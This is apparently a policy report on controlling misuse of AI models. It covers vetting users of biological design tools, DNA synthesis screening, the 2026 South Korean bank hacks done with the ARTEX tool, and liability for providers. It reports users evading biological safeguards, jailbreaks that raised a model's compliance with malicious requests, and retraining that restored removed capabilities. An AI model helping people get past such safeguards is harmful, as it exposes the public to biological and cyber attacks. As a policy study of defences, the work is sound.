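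Canadian law puts less weight on a single named victim. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), a man awaiting sentence had told a psychiatrist of his plan to kill prostitutes in one part of Vancouver. The Supreme Court of Canada allowed the psychiatrist to disclose this because there was a clear and imminent risk of death or serious injury to an identifiable group. It added that a danger can be urgent even if it is some way off. By that standard, a plan to attack a school might justify disclosure months before the attack. However, the court did not say that the psychiatrist had to disclose the plan.

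There is little evidence on whether the American duty saves lives, and some of it suggests that it does not. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), Griffin Edwards compared states that adopted different rules at different times and found that a mandatory duty to warn raised homicides by about 5%. He suggests that patients hide violent thoughts when they know a therapist must report them, and that therapists avoid dangerous patients, so fewer people get treatment. In a country with 20,000 homicides a year, 5% would be 1,000 deaths. That seems too many to depend on what people tell their therapists, so other differences between the states probably explain part of the result.

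Binder and McNiel (1996) asked trainee psychiatrists about warnings they had given. The trainees usually thought that a warning had done little harm to the treatment or had even helped it, particularly since most had discussed it with the patient first. But they were judging their own work, and the study leaves out patients who never mentioned their plans.

If Edwards is right about why the duty backfires, it could backfire more easily with chatbots, because users can switch to another one in a minute. According to OpenAI, after ChatGPT became more cautious in autumn 2025, Van Rootselaar wrote that she would use another AI model, and her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. If she did switch, a duty that applied only to OpenAI would not have covered most of what she wrote to chatbots in the last months before the attack.

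## Access to AI for biology

AI companies have stronger reasons to screen users before giving them access in biology than in any other field. If a company fails to catch a fraud in time, it can still ban the culprit, and the victims may get their money back, but a ban achieves very little once someone has started an epidemic.

### Harm that nobody can pay for or undo

COVID-19 cost the US economy trillions of dollars, as AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) notes. No attacker could pay for harm on that scale, so the threat of damages would not deter an attack. The harm is also irreversible because nobody can recall a virus that is already spreading, whereas a company can restore its computers from backups after a break-in.

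Investigators may never find out who caused a deliberate outbreak, because it can look like a natural one. Even an obvious attack can take years to solve. In 2001 somebody mailed anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The FBI took until 2008 to settle on Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army laboratory, and he killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. A scientific panel later concluded that the laboratory evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from.

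Some attackers do not fear punishment. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose leader preached that the world was about to end, tried several times in the early 1990s to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin. It had money and trained scientists, yet those attempts apparently harmed nobody. It eventually killed people with nerve gas instead. Biological attacks have been rare partly because they are difficult. Whether AI providers should screen users therefore depends on how much easier AI makes such attacks.

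### How much AI helps novices

AI helps novices write better plans for acquiring biological weapons. In a small trial that Anthropic ran in 2025, people had up to two days to write such a plan. Plans written with the help of Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average, against 25% for plans written with only the internet. Anthropic released the model with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help novices acquire these weapons.

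*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on biology problems solvable at a computer. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it. They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. About 90% said the models' safeguards gave them little trouble.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which the research organisation Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI on laboratory tasks that resemble steps in producing a virus. Only four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers' best estimate was that AI made success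 on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but their margin of error ran from 0.74 times, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.6 times.

In mid-2025, AI could explain a procedure much better than it could teach someone to carry it out. That is still reassuring, but less so now that models are far more capable. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) also describes automated laboratories that can run experiments with little or no human involvement. A novice who can hire such a laboratory needs less manual skill.

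### Judging the scientist as well as the sequence

Some biological AI tools design proteins or whole genomes and produce sequences, strings of letters that stand for the building blocks of a protein or of DNA. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, argue that the organisation hosting such a tool cannot keep it safe by examining what it produces. Users can get around keyword filters. Software that compares a new sequence with known pathogens will miss a danger that resembles none of them. No software can reliably predict from a sequence whether an unfamiliar protein will be toxic. A host that judges only content must therefore refuse a lot of ordinary research or release designs it does not understand. The paper proposes that the host consider whether it trusts the user.

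This argument is weaker for chatbots, because a request for instructions on making a known weapon is fairly easy to recognise, as Cunningham and colleagues found with their classifiers. It may also be too pessimistic about variants of known threats. Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used AI to redesign dangerous proteins on a computer, and DNA companies' screening software at first failed to detect many of them. After an update, it detected about 97% of the designs most likely to work. Nobody has a comparable result for designs that resemble nothing in nature.

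Feldman and colleagues' scheme has three tiers, modelled on how banks combine identity checks with monitoring. In the first tier, scientists apply for access through their university, company or hospital, which confirms their identity and vouches for their project. The tool's host decides which institutions to trust, for example by asking whether they have a biosafety committee, and sets stricter requirements for a tool that designs genomes than for a small protein model. It also refuses anyone who is on a government sanctions list or has been convicted of biological weapons offences.

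A university knows its staff much better than an AI company does, and it has more to lose than any individual employee. If it keeps vouching for people who misuse a tool, the tool's host can cut off the whole university. But an employer mostly checks whether a scientist is competent, which reveals little about the scientist's intentions. Exclusion lists would stop hardly anyone who had not already been caught. And if 2,000 institutions could vouch for people and 1% of them were careless, an attacker would have 20 to choose from.

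In the second tier, software compares each design with known pathogens and harmful functions. If the design resembles one, the host checks it against the project the scientist declared. Sequences that look like influenza are expected from someone developing an influenza vaccine, but someone who said he was studying mitochondria (the parts of a cell that supply its energy) would have to explain them. This tier relies on the same software that Feldman and colleagues consider inadequate, but the software does not have to be nearly as accurate here because a false alarm leads to a question and perhaps a delay. The tier's weakness is that an attacker can declare a vaccine project from the start.

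The third tier checks for patterns over months, such as repeated flags or work that drifts away from the declared project. A person must review the evidence before the host suspends anyone. That is sensible because scientists often change direction, for instance to follow up a good result. Feldman and colleagues admit that a careful insider who moves slowly would still be hard to detect.

They also want hosts to share a list of people and institutions that have lost access, so that someone banned from one tool cannot move to another, as they can after an ordinary account ban. But sharing the list would make mistakes much more harmful, because a biologist wrongly accused by one host could lose every important tool in her field. The proposal leaves appeals to each host.

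### Matching categories of answers to users

A general model needs a different arrangement because it answers questions about both recipes and viruses. Wybitul's scheme, which matches categories of answers to users' credentials, suits it better. He would start with a single locked category covering advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and advanced computer security. To unlock it, users would have to prove that they belong to a recognised institution by providing a work email address and confirmation from someone authorised to speak for the institution.

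One of his examples is a question about which features of a virus's surface human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might ask this, and so might someone trying to make a virus that escapes immunity. If the system places the answer in a locked category with high confidence, it withholds the answer and shows the user which credential is missing. In borderline cases it answers but keeps a more detailed log for later review. Verified users get their answers without interruption, while the system logs their use in the background.

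This partly avoids the problem that Feldman and colleagues identify, because the software only has to recognise that an answer is about advanced virology, which is much easier than working out whether it is dangerous. It also helps against an attacker who splits a harmful question into innocent-looking pieces, since most of the pieces would still be about virology. However, it also locks many harmless answers, including some that a student could find in a library.

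Wybitul also suggests how a model itself could recognise the category. During training, virology examples would change only a small, separate part of the network, and a "gate" would be trained to switch that part on whenever it was needed. Each time the gate opened, the system would check the user's credentials. The gate would be part of the model, whereas an ordinary external classifier is usually smaller than the model it monitors and may miss things the model could recognise. Researchers have used the underlying technique in small models, but Wybitul has not shown that it works in large ones.

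His institutional check is weaker than Feldman and colleagues' because it confirms only that someone works at an institution. Nobody there approves the project or faces consequences if the description of it is false. The two proposals would work well together. A university would vouch for a project, and the provider would unlock only the categories that the project needs.

### What AI companies do now

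The closest existing example is OpenAI's programme for GPT-Rosalind, a model for drug discovery and other biological research. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced the programme on 16 April, only for approved business customers in the United States. Amgen and Moderna were among the first users. Since 11 September, eligible organisations anywhere have been able to apply.

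During the preview, organisations using OpenAI's *Request access* form had to show that they did legitimate research with a clear public benefit. They also needed a procedure for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by their own staff and a named person responsible for safety. They could give access only to people with an approved need for it, and the person who submitted the form had to show a government ID. As in Feldman and colleagues' first tier, OpenAI vets the organisation, which then vets its scientists.

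GPT-Rosalind is capable enough to be worth protecting. On a task of predicting what unpublished RNA sequences do, its best of ten attempts beat more than 95% of 57 scores from human experts. But it outperformed GPT-5.4, a general OpenAI model of the time, on only six of 11 research tasks. OpenAI also gave all users of its general models a free add-on that connects to more than 50 biological databases and tools. An attacker whom OpenAI denied access to GPT-Rosalind could therefore still have used a general model that was nearly as good at much of the work, though with its biological safeguards on.

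Those safeguards matter more than the vetting because they apply to far more people. OpenAI has offered up to $50,000 to anyone who finds a universal jailbreak, a single trick that defeats all of ChatGPT's biological safeguards. In September, Anthropic reported that some users had got around its biological safeguards and its regional restrictions. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic described these users as "working scientists" and did not claim that they meant any harm. If honest scientists evade safeguards to do their work, evasion is poor evidence of bad intent, and reviewers must sort through more innocent cases. Verified access would give those scientists less reason to evade the safeguards.

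No American law requires any of this. A federal policy of July 2026 restricts dangerous experiments on pathogens, but it does not prohibit purely computational research unless a country or organisation of concern is involved.

### Checks on DNA orders

A genetic sequence designed with AI cannot infect anyone until somebody makes it. Most laboratories order synthetic DNA online from specialist companies, many of which verify the customer and compare the order with known pathogens and toxins. If there is a match, an employee asks the customer what the order is for. This check works whichever AI model helped with the design, even one that keeps no logs and has no safeguards.

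It has not always worked well. In a test that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) described in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped disguised orders for pieces of a dangerous virus. The United States relied largely on suppliers' own assurances until 5 November 2026, when the White House issued a stricter national policy. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main rules:

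- Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of 50 or more letters, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- A new benchtop machine must refuse any job that approved screening software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
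- A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It does not cover privately funded purchases, so a company or an individual can still look for a supplier that does no screening. In June, scientists and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in an open letter, GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Two bipartisan bills in Congress could close this gap, but neither had become law by mid-November.

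*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays comments from the journal *Science* by biosecurity experts, who welcomed the policy but criticised its gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT said that orders shorter than 50 letters are not checked. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that benchtop machines already in laboratories are exempt, and that there are other ways to alter a pathogen's DNA. The government also gave most of the work to its standards institute, NIST, without guaranteeing funding.

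Technical progress has made the gap for short orders more serious. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) of Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity projects, write that checking gene-length orders is no longer enough by itself because of new methods of assembling DNA from short pieces. They add that AI agents may have made many current screening procedures inadequate unless developers fix them.

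Their goal for 2030 is that more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers, and that 90% correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 90% of the suppliers that screen catch a given order, an attacker who picks a supplier at random has a 72% chance of being refused. If he tries three, there is a 63% chance that at least one will ship the order and a 98% chance that at least one will refuse. If a supplier that refuses also reports him, the police may reach him before he can use what he bought. The new reporting duty could therefore be as useful as the refusals.

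The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (October 2024) is meant for everyone who buys or sells synthetic DNA in the country, but following it is voluntary. In August 2026 ministers were considering a law that would require suppliers to verify that their customers are legitimate, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026).

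The European Union has no common rule yet either. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025, partly because national screening rules were "divergent or absent", according to the text held by the Council of the EU. Health ministers first debated it on 16 June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*. Both they and the European Parliament must agree before it becomes law. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread without such laws, because foreign suppliers would have to meet those rules to sell to American customers.

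### Scientists who would lose access

Requiring institutions to vouch for users is hardest on people who don't belong to one. Feldman and colleagues see little reason for someone with no affiliation who does no cutting-edge research to use a tool that could help design a pandemic virus. They would let a university sponsor outsiders, such as independent researchers. But the university would risk its own access for someone it does not employ, and many universities would probably refuse. A retired virologist or the founder of a two-person company might have good reasons to use such a tool but find nobody willing to vouch for them.

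Researchers in poorer countries face a similar problem on a larger scale. Feldman and colleagues suggest that a host could look for a biosafety committee, American federal funding or an existing relationship with the institution. A hospital laboratory in rural Uganda may have none of these, though it could be among the first to detect a new disease. GPT-Rosalind was closed to everyone outside the United States for almost five months. Wybitul concedes that access controls create inequities, and hopes that better verification will reduce them. A provider could also let a national public health institute or the World Health Organization vouch for these laboratories, since they already know many of them.

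These losses have to be weighed against a danger that nobody can measure well. Suppose 100,000 scientists apply for an advanced tool and one of them wants to start an epidemic that would do $10 trillion of damage. Reviewing each application costs $500, and the review wrongly turns away 5% of honest applicants, who lose $20,000 each. The total cost is about $150 million. If the tool would raise the attacker's chance of success by one in 10,000, the expected harm is $1 billion, and the review is worthwhile if it has at least a 15% chance of stopping him. If the tool would raise his chance by only one in 100,000, the expected harm is $100 million, and the review isn't worthwhile even if it is certain to stop him.

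A small change in an unknown number therefore reverses the answer. This is a good reason to restrict only the tools and topics that would help an attacker most. Checks have the largest benefit there, and the fewest honest people need access.

### Insiders and open models

Bruce Ivins would have passed every check described here. He worked for a government laboratory, had decades of experience and studied anthrax vaccines, so his employer would have vouched for him and his declared project would have explained any alarming result. The FBI found that he had worked late in his laboratory unusually often shortly before the anthrax letters were mailed in 2001. Feldman and colleagues' third tier is meant to detect this sort of change, which nobody was monitoring at the time.

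Screening also cannot restrict models that anyone can download, and developers cannot recall those already released. In a 2025 study, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed 57 biological AI tools and put 13 in their highest category of concern. About 60% of those 13 were fully open. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme cannot work for open tools and suggest that governments use research funding or export controls to keep the most capable future models on hosted services.

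Developers can try to make an open model less dangerous by leaving data out of its training. The developers of Evo 2, an open model that can write DNA sequences, excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. Other researchers later found that further training could restore some of the missing ability. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reports that more than 100 scientists have called for tighter controls on the most sensitive biological data. Those controls would make such retraining harder, but would also hinder vaccine researchers who need the same data.

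For now, many open tools are harder to use than a chatbot and produce designs that still need skilled laboratory work. People with those skills may not need the chatbot, and novices may not be able to use the open tools. Vetting users of hosted models is therefore most useful against people who have some training but need advice. It will become less useful as open general models improve.

### What logs add after approval

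Providers that monitor use have more time to respond to misuse in biology than in computer security. An AI agent can break into a network within hours, but growing and testing a pathogen takes weeks or months. A reviewer who notices a suspicious pattern a week late may still be able to prevent an attack. The provider would have to go to the police by then, because closing the account would not take away the information the user already got from the model.

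Monrad and colleagues are looking for better ways to pass such warnings to the authorities. They also want to combine signals from different parts of the supply chain. A vetted scientist who asks a model about a virus outside her project is probably just curious. If she also orders related DNA from a supplier she has never used and books time at a contract laboratory under another name, someone should call her employer. At present, the AI company, the DNA supplier and the laboratory each see only their own part of this activity.

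After an attack, investigators can also use logs to find out who asked about the pathogen before anyone else knew of the outbreak. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) treat identifying the attacker as a form of deterrence. The prospect of being identified should deter governments and scientists with careers to lose, but not someone who expects the world to end.

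But the logs must still exist when investigators need them. Under the new American policy, a certified DNA supplier must keep its records for at least eight years, while Anthropic normally deletes business customers' conversations with its strongest models after 30 days. Investigators who traced an outbreak six months later might find the DNA order but not the conversation that led to it. A provider could keep vetted biologists' logs for years with much less harm to privacy than keeping everyone's, because there are few of these biologists and they have already agreed to supervision. Drug companies would not want to leave unpatented designs with an outside firm for that long, but they could store the logs themselves, provided the supervised scientists could not delete them.

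## The 2026 attacks on South Korean banks and openly available tools

In late September 2026, someone began breaking into South Korean financial firms with an AI hacking tool that anyone could download for free. The intruder took data on about 25,000 people from Shinhan Bank and about 40,000 from Yegaram Savings Bank, according to *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026). KB Kookmin Bank said only 119 of its customers were affected.

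The tool, ARTEX, automates penetration testing. It has no AI model of its own and connects to other companies' models. A pseudonymous Chinese developer published it in July on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The American security firm CrowdStrike investigated the attacks, and its head of adversary research told Moon (2026), in *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door*, that the AI had done "all of it" for such an inexperienced attacker.

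### The firms and people affected

The attackers took data on about 67,000 people, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026). Korean regulators give higher figures because they also count other recent breaches at financial firms. By 14 October they had counted 16 breached firms and about 100,000 exposed records, including names and national identification numbers (Park, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*, 2026). By 5 November they had counted 37 firms, more than 470,000 records and about 1 billion won ($745,000) in stolen money (The Korea Times, *Over 470,000 pieces of personal data leaked from 37 financial firms*, 2026).

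Nobody has shown that one person carried out all the attacks. In early October the authorities thought that the same hacker had attacked at least six banks, according to Seoul Shinmun's *‘동일 해커’, 중국 AI로 최소 6개 은행 공격…“증권·카드·보험까지 시도* (2026). Ten days later regulators were still investigating whether a single group was behind the breaches. Investigators also found North Korean internet addresses, but they warned that addresses alone do not establish who was responsible, according to Jun's *Bithumb, Mirae Asset, Daishin join growing list of cyberattack victims* (2026).

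### How the attacker's own files exposed him

CrowdStrike traced the attacks it examined to one internet address. The server there ran ARTEX and had a publicly accessible folder. A document in the folder mentioned a second server, in Hong Kong, where more public folders held saved records of the attacker's sessions with AI tools. The targets in these records matched banks already in the news, which allowed a "high-confidence" link to the breaches, according to Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026).

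In one session, the user asked for a security researcher's résumé and supplied personal details. CrowdStrike thinks these details probably belong to the attacker, who would then be a 26-year-old man in southern China. The firm has only "moderate confidence" that the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money, according to AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) notes in *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* that the firm cannot confirm this particular man's link to the attacks. A man who answered a phone number in the report said he knew nothing about them. That may be true, since the user could have been writing the résumé for a friend or inventing the details.

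It is unclear from the records how much the attacker used Anthropic's models. ARTEX ran mainly on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The attacker also used Claude Code, which can work with other companies' models, and he ran some sessions on the Chinese model GLM-5.3 and the American model Grok 4.6. According to press reports, he asked Claude where people sell stolen Korean data. Bot Mutiny notes that nobody has said which model powered the remaining sessions. If Claude itself answered few of his requests, Anthropic had little of his activity to review.

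### Whether any control could have stopped him

An identity check at Anthropic would have made little difference, because the attacker did most of the work with other models. CrowdStrike thinks he probably reached DeepSeek through a reseller, so even a strict check by DeepSeek might have identified only the reseller. To stop him, everyone offering or reselling a good enough model would have needed to check their users.

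Provider logs could have helped more. DeepSeek or the reseller may have logged the attacks as they happened, but neither is known to have raised an alarm. The records that led to a suspect were the attacker's own, and CrowdStrike could read them only because he was careless. A more experienced criminal would have locked the folders or deleted the files. Even such a criminal could not have deleted a provider's logs, though Korean police would have needed Chinese companies to hand them over.

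The developer of ARTEX stated on its GitHub page that nobody should use it to test real systems online. On 8 October the developer made the project closed-source and denied responsibility for illegal use, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026). By then others had copied it. The FBI says that copies, modified versions and a paid edition still circulate, and that in early November researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a China-linked espionage group that adopted the tool.

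A legal duty to withdraw a misused tool therefore achieves little once people have downloaded it. A duty to vet users first would conflict with open-source licensing, which lets anyone who has the code pass it on. It would also be hard to impose on an anonymous developer abroad. GitHub is easier to find, and a government could require it to review attack tools before publishing them. But GitHub would then have to judge a great many legitimate security projects.

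Prosecution is more promising here than against state-backed hackers, because the Chinese government has no obvious reason to protect a freelance thief. China does not extradite its own citizens, but it can try them for hacking. Its foreign ministry said only that it was not familiar with the case and that China opposes hacking. South Korea enlarged its police team from 28 to 43 people and added specialists in international cooperation (Jhoo, 2026, *Police expand financial hacking probe team to 43, add forensic specialists*).

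The attackers remain unidentified in 16 of 18 suspected overseas attacks since 2024, according to a lawmaker's figures reported in the Korea Herald's *Attackers unidentified in most hacking attacks on financial firms* (2026). If police could arrest the attackers in half of the cases they solve, and courts gave each one five years, the expected sentence would be a little over three months per attack.

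Suing the attacker would recover almost nothing. After a huge credit card data leak came to light in 2014, Korean courts awarded many victims 100,000 won each. At that rate, 67,000 people would be owed 6.7 billion won, or about $5 million. The attacker was asking a chatbot to write his résumé, which suggests he is unlikely to have that much money.

### When misusers switch tools

The earlier comparison assumed that screening keeps out 80% of misusers and that they find no similar help elsewhere. Suppose three-quarters of the misusers kept out switch to a free tool and do 90% as much harm with it. Screening then prevents only 26% of the harm. For screening to be better than doing nothing, the harm per misuser must now exceed $3.5 million, up from about $1.1 million.

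Screening can even increase harm if it drives misusers away from a provider that monitors them. In the earlier example, 42 of 100 misusers succeeded under monitoring alone. If the provider adds screening, it refuses 80 of the 100, but 60 of those switch and do as much harm as 54 successful misusers. Of the 20 it admits, about eight succeed despite the monitoring. The total harm equals that of about 62 successful misusers, compared with 42 without screening. On these assumptions, screening helps only if the people it refuses do less than 42% of the harm they had planned. However, the example overstates the advantage of monitoring, because misusers who fear detection or lose their accounts can switch too.

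Honest people also leave AI providers for openly available tools. A law firm that does not want its papers stored can run an open-weight model on its own computers, which protects its clients' privacy better than any promise from a provider. A freelance penetration tester who cannot get approval from Anthropic or OpenAI may turn to a tool like ARTEX. The more honest professionals do this, the less anyone can infer from a person's use of such a tool.

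It is not known how often the controls cause attackers to switch models. The FBI says DeepSeek's cheaper "Flash" models are the most common choice in the ARTEX systems that attackers run. It attributes this to the models' capability, low price and lack of "observable guardrails" when a user presents the work as penetration testing. An attacker might have chosen them for the price alone.

### How far open models trail

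In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones in general ability. The gap in computer security may be larger. In September 2025 the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre found that the best American model it tested solved over 20% more security and programming tasks than DeepSeek's best. Both results are more than a year old, but RUSI has observed more recently that some open models come close to closed ones on hacking tests, which suggests that the gap has not grown much.

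Even a short lag matters a lot when abilities improve this quickly. AI models first beat the British institute's small test network in April 2026 and its hardest network in December. If open models are six months behind, which is twice Epoch's estimate, an open model could probably beat the small network already and the hardest one by about June 2027.

A criminal with an ordinary account, unlike the institute, has to use a closed model with its safeguards on. In the Commerce Department's 2025 tests, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests after a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. A criminal may find a slightly weaker model more useful if it complies with requests that a better one refuses.

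The Korean attacker got in through supporting systems that employees and loan brokers used, so he did not need to defeat a bank's best defences. A cheap model may work as well as the best one against a neglected system. Controls on the best closed models therefore protect well-defended organisations more than careless ones.

### Why licence terms deter so little

Some developers of open-weight models attach a licence that forbids harmful uses. The best-known legal analysis of such terms, Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley's *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), argues that American courts probably would not enforce them. A software licence usually permits copying that the copyright owner could otherwise forbid. But copyright protects human creative work, and a model's weights are calculated by a training process, so they may not qualify. If they don't, a user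 who ignores the licence does not infringe copyright.

The developer could sue for breach of contract instead. But a person who got the files from a third party may never have agreed to a contract, and Henderson and Lemley warn that federal copyright law may override contract claims that try to create similar rights. They also found that developers had never asked a court for damages or an order to stop when someone broke their terms. Developers had suspended accounts for such breaches, but an open-weight model has no accounts to suspend.

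Even a fully enforceable licence would be a weak deterrent. The developer has no logs of use, so it seldom learns of a breach. Stealing a bank's data is already a serious crime, and someone willing to risk prison will not worry about breaking a licence. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military tool on Meta's Llama model, whose terms prohibit military use. Meta called this unauthorised but could not switch the model off.

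Many open models have no such terms. DeepSeek released its R1 model in 2025 under the MIT licence, which allows any use. Restrictions on use probably influence reputable companies, whose lawyers read them. Henderson and Lemley would rather legislators banned harmful uses directly, since private terms can also discourage honest research and competition.

### Holding back release

Developers lose control of an open model once they publish it. Before then, they can test the model and withhold any version that would help attackers too much, or delay release until defenders have had time to prepare. Withholding or delaying a model achieves little if a competitor publishes a similar one a month later.

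The case for publishing most models is strong. Outside researchers can study them without anyone's permission, and hospitals can use them without sending patient records to another company. Foreign users don't risk losing access overnight, as happened with Fable 5 in June. In July 2024 the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government watch for new risks instead. Models have become far better at hacking since then, so that conclusion needs reviewing, but the benefits the agency cited remain.

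Defenders also benefit from free attack tools. Security professionals have used Metasploit, an open-source collection of them, since 2003. A Korean bank could have run ARTEX on its own systems in August and found the vulnerabilities before the attackers did. But these tools help only organisations that test their own systems and fix what they find, and ARTEX had been public for less than three months when the attacks began.

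### Better defence by the banks

Stronger defences work no matter which model an attacker uses or where he lives. Banks are also much easier to regulate than hackers, because the state knows who they are and they can pay fines. By 8 October, Korean regulators had inspected 555 financial firms and found security deficiencies at 130 of them, including missing software updates and a lack of round-the-clock monitoring. They had repeatedly told firms to fix such problems after earlier breaches, so telling them again will not achieve much without penalties. Regulators now plan to hold chief executives and boards more accountable.

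They also want large firms to check for weaknesses at least twice a year instead of once, according to Do (2026), in *금융권 해킹사고 16곳·10만건 유출⋯금융위, 보안체계 전면 재점검*. Suppose firms' checks are spread evenly over the year and use the best closed model, and an equally good open model is released three months after the closed one. By the time attackers have the open model, only a quarter of firms will have looked for the flaws it can find if they check annually, compared with half if they check twice a year. If developers also held back the open model for another three months, every firm checking twice a year would have had time to look.

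More frequent checks at large firms would miss many of the weakest firms, since regulators found deficiencies most often at payment companies and online lenders. For smaller firms, regulators are considering a shared service that would monitor many companies' networks at once. Lee (2026) reports in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* that they may also relax the rules separating banks' internal networks from the internet, so that banks can use AI to defend themselves. That could help banks notice attacks sooner, but each new connection would give them another system to keep patched.

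## Making AI developers pay for their users' misuse

A burglar who uses an AI model to help him rob a freight company probably cannot pay for the damage, even if the police catch him. The model's developer has money, is easy to find and could have refused his requests. If a court made the developer pay, the victim would get compensation and the developer would have a reason to stop the next burglar.

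In law, a gatekeeper is a third party that can stop wrongdoing by withholding its help. The accountants and lawyers of a fraudulent company are typical examples. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should hold such parties liable for misconduct that they neither committed nor mainly profited from.

### When a gatekeeper should pay

Kraakman thought that gatekeeper liability was likely to work only under four conditions:

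- Realistic penalties cannot deter the wrongdoers themselves.
- Gatekeepers do not have enough reason of their own to stop them.
- Gatekeepers can stop them reliably, even if the wrongdoers have other places to go.
- The law can get gatekeepers to detect misconduct at a reasonable cost.

AI misuse often meets the condition about penalties, since neither the South Korean bank hacker nor the state-backed group that used Claude Code had much to fear from a court. Providers often have too little reason to act as well. An AI company that harms its customers loses business, but the freight company isn't a customer, so it can't take its business elsewhere. In *The case for AI liability*, Weil (2025) gives such harm to outsiders as one of the main reasons for making AI companies pay.

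Wrongdoers can often get help elsewhere, which limits how much misuse liability can prevent. If Anthropic refuses to help a burglar and he can get the same help from an open-weight model, making Anthropic pay mostly just changes which model he uses. Liability therefore does the most good for abilities that only a few hosted models have. Some misuse is also harder to detect than others. Comparing uploads with known illegal images is easy, but finding out whether a network's owner agreed to a security test requires asking someone.

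Gatekeeper liability has flaws even where it suits the problem well. Tuch notes in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* that gatekeepers may care more about escaping liability than about preventing wrongdoing, and that they depend on income from the clients they are supposed to watch. An AI company loses little by banning a subscriber who pays $20 a month, but it may hesitate to cut off a reseller that brings in millions. When several gatekeepers deal with the same client, they may also leave gaps between them, which an attacker can exploit by planning with one company's model and writing his code with another's.

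The legal scholars Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels proposed a different duty, based on the rules for banks. Gatekeepers would report their suspicions to a regulator and gain immunity from later suits if they acted in good faith. Such a rule would have given OpenAI a reason to report the Tumbler Ridge shooter. Tuch supports the proposal but finds the immunity hard to design. If it is narrow, reporting could make the gatekeeper's position worse, because the report proves that it had noticed a warning sign. Broad immunity would give a company little reason to investigate further once it has sent a report, so an AI company could report a suspicious user and leave the account open.

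### How a liable provider would choose its controls

A government that requires identity checks has to judge whether they are worth their cost. If it instead makes providers pay for harm, it can leave that judgement to them, since they know their users better. A provider then picks the combination of controls with the lowest total cost, including the damages it expects to pay. It might screen biologists, monitor programmers and do neither for users who want help with poetry.

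But the provider counts only the costs it bears. In the earlier comparison, screening cost $9 per user, of which about $4 fell on honest people who were wrongly refused. Monitoring cost $1.05 per user, of which $1 was for privacy and storage. A fully liable provider that ignored those costs would start monitoring when the harm per misuser reached about $9,000, although monitoring is worth its full cost only above about $180,000. It would add screening at about $1.5 million instead of $2.7 million.

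Customers with bargaining power can correct some of this. Objections from banks and other regulated firms led Anthropic to let businesses keep their own logs. A single subscriber has much less influence.

The provider has the same bias when it decides whether to answer a particular question. For example, the answer to a security question might be worth $200 to an honest user and earn the provider $1, but let a misuser do $1 million of harm. Answering does more good than harm if fewer than about one in 5,000 askers is a misuser. A provider liable for all the harm would answer only if fewer than one in a million were. It could charge more for such answers instead. A penetration testing firm might pay the higher price, but a volunteer who maintains free software probably wouldn't.

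*The economics of platform liability* (Lefouili and Madio, 2022) analyses how stricter liability affects an online platform's prices, terms, business model and investments. An AI company might respond to stricter liability by ending free accounts or refusing to serve a whole profession. It might also make its checks slightly stricter than its rivals', because misusers go where checks are weakest. If every provider does this, they all check more than is useful, and misusers can find weaker checks only by turning to open models.

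### Negligence and strict liability

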